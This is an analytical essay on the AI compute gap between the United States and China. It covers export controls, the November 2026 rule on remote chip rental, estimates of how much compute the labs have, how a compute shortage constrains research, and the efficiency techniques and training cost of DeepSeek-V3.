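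Chips drawing 1.5 gigawatts would have the processing capacity of about 750,000 B300s if they were all B300s, or a little over 400,000 if they were all H100s, which do less work for the same electricity. Either would be several times the capacity of Huawei's output for 2026. The data do not show who uses the chips. A smuggled server may go to a cloud company that rents it to a lab, or to a buyer with no connection to language models.

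### Overseas rental and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could legally rent remote access to chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Only the hardware counted as an export, so a data centre in Malaysia could import B300s and rent them to a company in Beijing, whose engineers would use them remotely.

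Moonshot is an example of how much a lab can come to depend on renting chips outside China. It released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro while renting was still legal. If its forecast of longer gaps between releases is right, access to those chips lets it release two large models a year instead of one. The forecast is not neutral, because the company has an interest in how governments see this dependence, but it gives a better idea of what losing access would mean than any count of chips.

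*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents on what Chinese companies could be using remotely. This is 270,000 to 3.6 million B300-equivalents, since a B300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. The paper reasonably concludes that the actual amount is unknown because cloud companies do not publish it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the law on 19 November. It now requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the exporter knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one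 of those places. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

"Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, as Morrison Foerster explain. That is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If 760 H200s sustain 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the run would last almost a year. A lab can still run experiments on that many chips, but it can't train a competitive large model on them.

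It could also serve a modest number of users. A model with 3 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up 3 terabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 22 chips are barely enough to hold the parameters, and 32 would leave some room for the KV cache. The threshold therefore allows about two dozen copies of the model.

BIS has anticipated that a lab might try to rent 700 chips in each of ten places. It applies the limit to linked data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A training run across ten sites would clearly count, but ten separate services for ten groups of customers might not if the operator really kept them apart. BIS also covers changes of use, so a data centre that imported its chips for a European bank needs a licence before it rents them to a Chinese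 lab.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 and never enforced.

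The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be important. Online shops and social networks use AI chips to choose which products or videos to show, and BIS does not regard this as the same kind of threat. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large services like this outside China. Chips that rank videos can often run a language model too, so BIS will have to find out what a company does with the chips as well as who is renting them.

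Suppliers reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of their work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), put the value of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may now train at home and serve users from abroad.

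That would suit the threshold, since separate copies of a model do not have to work together as one system. Open weights also help, because an American or Singaporean company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and serves it to its own customers is using the chips for itself, and the rule probably doesn't apply. Moonshot would keep some of its users but lose at least part of the revenue.

How much compute the labs lose will depend on enforcement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that BIS now has to administer. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such an arrangement before. Washington could enforce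 the controls robustly or bargain them away in a deal with Beijing, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers something in between more likely. The controls have gaps however strictly they are enforced. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How much compute the labs have

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) estimates the compute available to individual developers. The five largest American developers average 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, and the five largest Chinese developers average 130,000. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 to 18. For the largest labs, that ratio matches the low end of Lin Junyang's guess.

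Compute is distributed very unevenly among Chinese labs. Pilz and Khan put ByteDance Seed at about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than half of the top five's combined 650,000. The other four average 75,000. DeepSeek has about 35,000, a tenth of ByteDance's compute, which is roughly the same ratio as between the average Chinese and American developers. The average American developer has four times as much as ByteDance and 39 times as much as DeepSeek. This spread allows comparisons among Chinese labs as well as with American ones.

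DeepSeek's total of 35,000 B300-equivalents could consist of 35,000 B300s, about 88,000 H200s or nearly 600,000 H20s. That is a lot of compute by the standards of two years ago. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train V3 in little more than a day. In practice, DeepSeek uses some of this compute for serving and experiments, and it now trains larger models.

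The American lead in compute is 10 to 1 in arithmetic but only about 6 to 1 in memory bandwidth, because the chips Chinese labs have been able to get have more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic. A B300 does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H200 but reads its memory only 1.7 times as fast. If American labs used only B300s and Chinese labs only H200s, a lead of 10 to 1 in arithmetic would be 6.7 to 1 in bandwidth. H20s reduce it further, since each has half the bandwidth of a B300 and only 6 per cent of the arithmetic. In this simplified case, Chinese labs would have to get only 2 or 3 per cent of their arithmetic from H20s to bring the ratio down to 6 to 1. The real mix also includes older Nvidia chips, Google's and Amazon's own designs and Huawei's Ascends, but the American lead is still smaller in bandwidth than in arithmetic.

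The relevant ratio depends on the workload. Pretraining processes large batches of text at once and keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the 10 to 1 figure describes it better. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read parameters and cached text from memory, so bandwidth is often the limit. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of generation. The American advantage is therefore smaller in serving and in parts of post-training than in pretraining.

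### Why the estimates differ

Published ratios run from 5 to 1 up to more than 100 to 1, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source of estimate | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Average compute of the top five developers | 10 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | The same, by memory bandwidth | 6 to 1 |
| Parrack | National AI compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
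| Freedom Frequency | National compute capacity, November 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | AI supercomputers by location, early 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | American and Huawei chip output in 2026 | 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 |

The figures at the bottom cover new chips, not the stock that labs already have. The Institute for Progress (2025) calculated its 31 to 1 ratio for a hypothetical year in which China got no American chips, legally or otherwise. In practice, Chinese companies have access to smuggled and rented chips, as well as chips they bought over several earlier years. These high ratios indicate where the stocks would head if controls were perfectly enforced, not what a Chinese researcher can use today.

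Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, compare whole countries, but their estimates are close to Pilz and Khan's. All three estimates could be somewhat wrong in the same direction, since anyone estimating Chinese compute has to guess the extent of smuggling and rental.

Epoch AI counted AI supercomputers by location in 2025 and put about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. A cluster in Malaysia that a Singaporean company owns and ByteDance rents would count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by owner and Chinese by user. Pilz and Khan count by user, which is the right choice for research because ByteDance's engineers can train a model on the cluster wherever it is.

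Epoch's ratio is half of Pilz and Khan's, even though Epoch counts compute by location, which leaves out everything Chinese companies use abroad and should make the American lead look larger. Epoch counted early in 2025, before much of the recent American building. It also included clusters owned by governments, universities and companies with no frontier lab, while Pilz and Khan compare only the largest developers. In the United States, a few of those developers hold a very large part of the total. China's compute seems to be spread over more owners, so its labs trail American labs by more than the country trails the United States in total compute.

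According to Epoch data used in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the main American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Everyone else, including China, shares the remaining 4 million, or 1.6 million B300-equivalents. The 650,000 that Pilz and Khan attribute to the top five Chinese developers would fit within that, even before subtracting the compute they rent from the American share.

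The estimates of rental and smuggling are harder to reconcile with the labs' total compute. The upper bound for rental, 3.6 million B300-equivalents, is more than five times what the top five developers use from all sources, and can hardly be right unless many other Chinese companies are renting too. The lower bound, 270,000, would be about 40 per cent of the top five's total. Smuggled chips worth 400,000 to 750,000 B300-equivalents could account for most or all of what these labs have, which leaves little room for legal purchases, Huawei chips and rental. Either most of the smuggled chips go to other users, or SemiAnalysis has overestimated their number, or Pilz and Khan have underestimated the labs' compute. Pilz and Khan's interval of 6 to 18 is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

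Without licences, the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad should shrink from February 2027, and counts of Chinese compute by user and by location will then be closer. Labs with their own chips in China can carry on much as before, but Moonshot will have to find replacements in China, where Huawei's entire output for 2026 may be less than half of what ByteDance already has.

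## How a shortage of compute limits research

Researchers who lose access to chips find it harder to learn which of their ideas are good, because the most informative tests use the most compute.

### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change to the attention layers that might let a model learn more from the same text. The obvious test is to train a small model with the change and another without it. A common rule for making good use of a small budget is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. With D = 20 × N, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D becomes

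C ≈ 120 × N²

so a model with ten times as many parameters takes a hundred times the compute.

A single small trial is weak evidence that a new method works, because two runs of the same method with different random starting values end with slightly different scores, and a new method often needs different settings from the old one. A careful researcher therefore repeats the trial many times. If the gain persists, the lab tries the method on larger models, where the gain may grow, shrink or disappear, and then tests it together with other changes planned for the next release. The table gives rough estimates of the compute needed, in days of work for one Nvidia H200 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

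| Step | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small trial | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 |
| Twenty small trials | 1 billion | 20 billion each | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 70 |
| A larger test | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 350 |
| A still larger test | 30 billion | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3,100 |
| Final pretraining run | 50 billion active | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 260,000 |

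A lab that reserves 1,000 H200s for experiments has 30,000 chip-days a month. It could run more than 400 sets of twenty small trials in that time, or fewer than ten tests at 30 billion parameters. With 100 chips, it could still run about 40 sets of small trials a month, but could not quite finish one 30-billion-parameter test.

A shortage of compute does most harm between the small trials and the final training run, when a lab needs larger tests to see whether a method still works at scale. A lab without enough compute for these tests has to drop a promising method or risk using it in the final run, and a failed final run can waste months. If another lab has already published large-scale results for the method, a lab short of compute can rely on those results and adopt the method quickly without running the larger tests itself.

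A shortage of chips also slows researchers down, because they use the result of one experiment to design the next and can't run all their experiments at once. The test at 10 billion parameters takes about a day and a half on 256 chips and two weeks on 25. In a month, a researcher can run about twenty such tests one after another with 256 chips, but only two with 25.

David Cheng, an American investor at the venture capital firm DCM, published field notes on Chinese AI labs on 18 September 2026. Huxiu's Chinese digest of the notes, *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026), reports that the labs lack the compute for exploratory pretraining runs that might fail. They therefore also miss the runs that would have worked. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Cheng that the lab made its gains in post-training because it could not get high-performance chips. Post-training experiments can start from a model the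 lab already has, so they usually need less compute than pretraining a new one.

Cheng's account fits the arithmetic, but it would be hard to check. Nobody records the experiments that were never run, and researchers have an obvious reason to blame a chip shortage when they make few discoveries.

### How labs divide their chips

Labs rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments. Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose some of their spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to compare them with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Zhipu and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased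 models and other research.

The estimate for OpenAI covers 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI. That figure comes from investor documents and includes projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu had firmer totals for the two Chinese companies, but had to estimate the cost of the final runs from published details of the models, assumed chip efficiency and rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

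The figure for MiniMax also seems too high. Denain and Wu say they used spending from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, but their total of $141 million matches the calendar year 2024. According to MiniMax's listing document, the company spent $140.6 million on training-related cloud services in 2024, including $103.1 million in the first nine months, and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. The total for the intended period is therefore about $180 million, which would lower the share of final runs to about 18 per cent.

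A lab that learns from others should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's even after the correction, but Zhipu's is only slightly higher, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. The absolute amounts differ much more. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside final runs in 2024. Zhipu spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $150 million over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025, so OpenAI spent 24 to 30 times as much. Some of that money paid for idle chips and failed jobs, so the ratio of useful operations may be different. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

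Lin Junyang said that most of Qwen's compute went to "delivery" (ChinaTalk's translation), but other companies seem to divide their spending quite differently. The table combines Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI with Epoch's breakdown of spending at three other companies.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
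| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Zhipu | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The American figures are based on press reports. Zhipu's R&D figure is also doubtful. It is $183 million for six months, which leaves only $33 million for the previous six if Denain and Wu's full-year total of $216 million is right. China Innovation Watch puts Zhipu's compute spending for the half-year at 1.145 billion yuan, or about $159 million. R&D's share is about 95 per cent with either figure.

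Lin may still be right about Qwen. Zhipu earned most of its revenue at the time by installing models on customers' own hardware, so it had few users to serve with its own compute, whereas Qwen has Alibaba Cloud's many customers. Outsiders can't check Lin's claim because Alibaba doesn't publish accounts for the Qwen team, and Lin didn't say whether "delivery" included work such as adapting models for particular clients. The published accounts do show that at least one Chinese lab didn't use most of its compute for serving in 2025.

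MiniMax's accounts suggest how a lab can end up in Qwen's position. For every dollar it spent on serving users, MiniMax spent more than $11 on R&D compute in 2023, less than $6 in 2024 and less than $4 in the first nine months of 2025. Its revenue then grew from $53 million in those nine months to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu. If serving still took the same share of revenue, it would have cost about $83 million in that half-year, more than twice as much as in the first nine months of 2025. If MiniMax can't serve users more efficiently or rent more chips, this growth leaves fewer chips for research.

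### How much better a smaller lab would have to be

Economists describe how inputs combine to produce an output with a production function. A standard one for research is

R = A[aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

where R is research output, K is compute, L is research labour and a sets the weight of compute relative to labour. A is organisational efficiency, meaning how much a lab gets out of given amounts of compute and labour. The number r determines how easily researchers and chips can replace each other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution:

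s = 1/(1 − r)

If s is high, researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for example by designing better experiments or predicting results without running them. If s is near zero, each researcher needs a certain amount of compute, and hiring more researchers without buying more chips achieves nothing.

Take a lab with a = 0.5 and with A, K and L all equal to 1, so that R is also 1. Then cut its compute to a tenth. If s = 0.5, r is −1 and research output becomes

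R = [0.5 × 0.1⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1⁻¹]⁻¹ = 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18

The lab has to raise A by a factor of 5.5 to bring R back to 1 with the same researchers and the remaining chips. Here is the same calculation for other values of s, along with the number of researchers the lab would need if A stayed the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | R after the cut | Rise in A needed | Researchers needed if A stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
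| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.55 | 1.8-fold | 1.9 times as many |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2-fold | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 5.5-fold | No number is enough |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 0.10 | 10-fold | No number is enough |

(At s = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as r approaches zero it approaches R = A × K^a × L^(1−a).)

If s is 0.5, this lab can't get R above 0.2 no matter how many people it hires. China's large supply of able engineers would then do little to offset the chip shortage. If s is well above 1, a large and well-run team could make up for much of the shortage.

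The required rise in A also depends on a. When s = 1, a company that can buy as much of both inputs as it wants will devote a fraction a of its spending on them to compute. MiniMax spent $142 million on training-related cloud services and about $35 million on its research staff, including share awards, in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that a is nearer 0.8 than 0.5. If a is 0.8, a lab with a tenth of the compute would need a 6.3-fold rise in A, compared with 3.2-fold in the table.

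For research, K should also exclude chips that serve users. Suppose a lab has a tenth of OpenAI's compute and keeps 20 per cent of it for R&D, while OpenAI keeps 74 per cent. The lab then has about one thirty-seventh of OpenAI's research compute. With a = 0.5 and s = 1, it would need a sixfold rise in A to match OpenAI's research output with the same number of researchers. If it also kept 74 per cent for R&D, it would need a 3.2-fold rise. The lab's smaller R&D share, which its managers partly control, therefore nearly doubles the rise it needs.

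The culture explanation is a claim about A, which also includes everything else that raises output without adding chips or people, such as methods that other labs have published and answers from stronger models. A Chinese lab that produces a lot of research with little compute must have a high A, but its management may be only part of the reason.

### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate s from what AI labs bought. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, but the same number matters for a Chinese lab with many researchers and little compute. They reasoned that if compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, and labs respond by buying far more compute per employee, labs must find it easy to replace one with the other. In the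 standard model this gives a straight line:

ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the average salary and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is s.

Whitfill and Wu estimated s at 2.58 from 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With that value, a lab with a tenth of the compute in the example above would need only a 2.2-fold rise in A.

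In a second model, they replaced K with the number of experiments near the frontier that a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for training its models. They did this because a realistic test of a new method needs more compute as frontier models grow. With this change, the estimate of s was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two models give different results because a unit of compute has become much cheaper relative to salaries, while an experiment at the size of the latest models has become more expensive.

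The second model describes the position of Chinese labs better, since they are trying to match models that keep growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If a lab's compute for experiments stayed the same, after a year it could run only a quarter as many experiments at the scale of those models. Better extrapolation would help, because a lab that could reliably predict large-scale results from experiments a thousand times smaller could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one large experiment.

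The second model also relies on the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year, even though they want to measure its effect. Their staff numbers include employees outside research, and they filled gaps in the salary data with figures from job advertisements and similar sources. Only one of the four labs is Chinese, and the data cover it for only two years.

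Whitfill and Wu returned to the question with a larger team in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which treats the 2025 estimate as inconclusive. The team asks AI companies to publish how they divide R&D spending among people, data, experiment compute and running models for research, and proposes randomised experiments and surveys of managers. For example, a lab could give extra chips to randomly chosen teams and measure how much more they achieved.

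*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that historical data may never settle the matter because compute and software improved together. Progress that seems to have come from researchers' thinking may have depended on the growing supply of chips. The paper also lists ways round a shortage, including better extrapolation from small experiments, experiments that use less compute, and research that needs no experiments. Another economic model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves limits on experiment compute to future work. The value of s remains unknown. A shortage would be crippling if s were near zero, the low end of the range, and fairly mild if it were 2.58, the high end.

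### Whether new methods need large experiments

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from several hundred published models that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its statistical analysis suggested that these gains depended very little on model size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the period's main innovations.

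Most innovations saved little compute. Better optimisers and new ways of marking the position of words, for example, each gave less than a twofold gain. Adding all the tested changes to an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before the transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the effects of some changes overlapped.

The transformer's advantage, however, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to about 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain for an early transformer. They estimated another 3.7-fold gain from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which labs should increase parameters and training text in equal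 proportion. Together, these two advances made up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, a shortage of compute reduces the benefit of good ideas and makes them harder to recognise. A method that will save a large lab most of its compute may look only slightly useful in a small trial, and some such methods may even look harmful. For example, later work traced the error in the rule that Chinchilla replaced partly to the small size of the experiments behind it. OpenAI researchers had published the rule in 2020, and for two years labs that followed it trained large models on too little text.

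The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain depends on extrapolating far beyond that size, and a small error in the slope of the trend would change the answer greatly. Better settings might also have helped the LSTM at larger sizes. They did not test the effect of better data, and the study covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Their finding that the transformer's advantage grew with scale is better supported than their estimate of the gain.

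*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion for labs with few chips. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the papers that introduced them to estimate the compute behind each. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many processors, was tested without training a large model, but on hardware with a combined speed equal to about 50 H100s.

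Barnett's conclusion that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in countries such as China goes too far, because the compute figure for a successful paper excludes the failed experiments before it and the larger tests after it. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that this excluded compute is large, as most R&D compute does not go into any released model. Barnett acknowledges both omissions and also had to leave out methods that American labs keep secret. However, most of the researchers in the sample had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so some could have managed with less.

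The compute needed to develop new methods is also growing. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, it rose 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is about 1 per cent of what DeepSeek is thought to have today, so even a small Chinese lab could run several such projects at once if it had enough chips left after serving models and doing final training runs.

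The transformer shows how Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right. Its inventors at Google trained all the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. A single H100 could repeat that training in little more than a day. But much of the transformer's value appeared only when other researchers trained far larger versions. A lab with few chips could have invented the transformer but would have had trouble finding out how good it was.

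### What Chinese developers report

In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that China's best labs needed twice as much compute as the world's best to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were less efficient. They also got less out of their data, he said, which doubled the requirement again, to four times as much.

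By this estimate, a lab with a tenth of the chips had only a fortieth of the effective compute. Liang's estimate was rough and is now out of date. In 2025, Chinese labs' models matched or beat some American ones trained with the same compute, so the labs seem to have closed most of this gap, at least in final training runs. In terms of the production function, they raised A while K stayed low. Liang evidently thought that organisation mattered as well as compute. He said in the same interview that more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation, since otherwise big companies would have monopolised it. He thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people more than they lacked capital.

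DeepSeek was more specific in its technical report on V3.2, a model from December 2025. It said that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the lab planned to use more compute for pretraining. This explanation is plausible because a model learns most of its facts during pretraining, and it needs many parameters and a lot of text to learn the rare ones. Reinforcement learning can improve how a model reasons with those facts, but it adds few new ones. A shortage of training compute should therefore show up more clearly in the breadth of a model's knowledge than in its mathematics.

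Some labs are making large efforts to get more chips. Huxiu reports that Cheng met one that had built roads and bridges in a remote part of Southeast Asia so it could install prefabricated data centres there.

A pretraining researcher in Shanghai also told Cheng that Chinese models lag as agents because they have too few tools to practise on. American software companies usually let other programs call their products through documented interfaces, so a model can learn to book a meeting, search a database and file a report in realistic conditions. Chinese software is more closed, and fewer Chinese businesses use online software. A lab can build its own practice environments, as Zhipu did for programming, but extra chips alone would not provide them.

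## Whether scarcity makes labs more inventive

With fewer chips, researchers can test fewer ideas, but they may also look harder for ideas that save compute. People who make this argument usually point to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's weakened H800 chips and released in December 2024. It performed about as well as some of the leading closed models of the time. If US export controls forced DeepSeek to invent the methods behind this result, they made a rival of the United States better at research.

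Scarcity could also change what researchers work on without making them more inventive overall. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. They can't spend that time on other problems, so a lab that halves the memory its model needs may be giving up a discovery it would have made with more chips.

### The methods behind DeepSeek-V3

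When a model writes an answer, it uses attention to take account of everything already in the session. In each layer, every earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that indicates what the token is relevant to, and a value, a list that carries its content. The model compares the current token's query with all the keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the chips store them in the KV cache.

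Large models have many attention heads, which do this in parallel. V3 has 128 heads, and each key and each value has 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version:

c = W × h

where h is the model's internal representation of the token, W is a matrix that the model learns during training, and c has only 512 numbers. Two more learned matrices turn c back into keys and values for all the heads. Another 64 numbers, which the heads share, record the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer than 32,768.

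V3 has 61 layers and each number takes two bytes, so the cache needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 4 megabytes for ordinary attention. A session of 128,000 tokens needs 9 gigabytes, which fits easily into an H800's 80 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary attention would need 512 gigabytes, more than six H800s can hold.

The 57-fold saving overstates DeepSeek's advantage over other labs, because they had already stopped using ordinary attention in their large models. Many had adopted grouped-query attention, a Google method from 2023 in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with two such models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B needed 4.7 times as much cache per token as V3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 7.3 times as much.

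V3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic it needs. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts. The model scores them for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one expert that handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, took 2,448 billion.

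If the model kept using the same few experts, the chips that hold the others would sit idle. Labs usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty also makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). After every training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the model uses but not how much weight their outputs get.

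DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can in theory process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so software has to rescale numbers to fit, and a single very large number can shrink the small ones almost to zero. The engineers reduced this problem by rescaling in small groups, such as 128 numbers at a time. They also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test with sums of 4,096 terms, so they moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that from 16-bit training.

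Mixture-of-experts models create a lot of traffic because the experts sit on different chips and every token has to be sent to the experts that process it. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links within a server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Without careful scheduling, the chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation.

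DeepSeek responded with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data into the model from both ends and lets the chips calculate on one batch while they exchange data for another. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, then reaches the right chips over the faster links inside. Managing this traffic during training occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, leaving them unavailable for model arithmetic.

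Zhao and colleagues designed a new number format to reduce the traffic further. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than standard 8-bit formats, but they never used it because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100 per cent to the time the exchange took. Engineers with faster links would have had less reason to design such a format.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

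DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, on the assumption that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from the model's size and a standard rule for the amount of training text.

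DeepSeek excludes earlier research and trial runs from the total, which also omits salaries and the cost of developing the R1-type reasoning model used to improve V3 in post-training. Buying 2,048 H800s at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax, roughly 10 to 18 per cent, all the compute behind V3 would have cost $31 million to $58 million at the rental price used in the total.

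The $5.6 million can therefore be compared with the cost of another final run, but not with a lab's annual budget. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 11.6 times V3's pretraining time. Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and V3 on 14.8 trillion, so at the operations per token given above, Llama's training took 10.3 times as many operations. Fewer operations explain nearly all of DeepSeek's saving in chip-hours, and the remaining factor of 1.1 comes from performing more operations per chip-hour.

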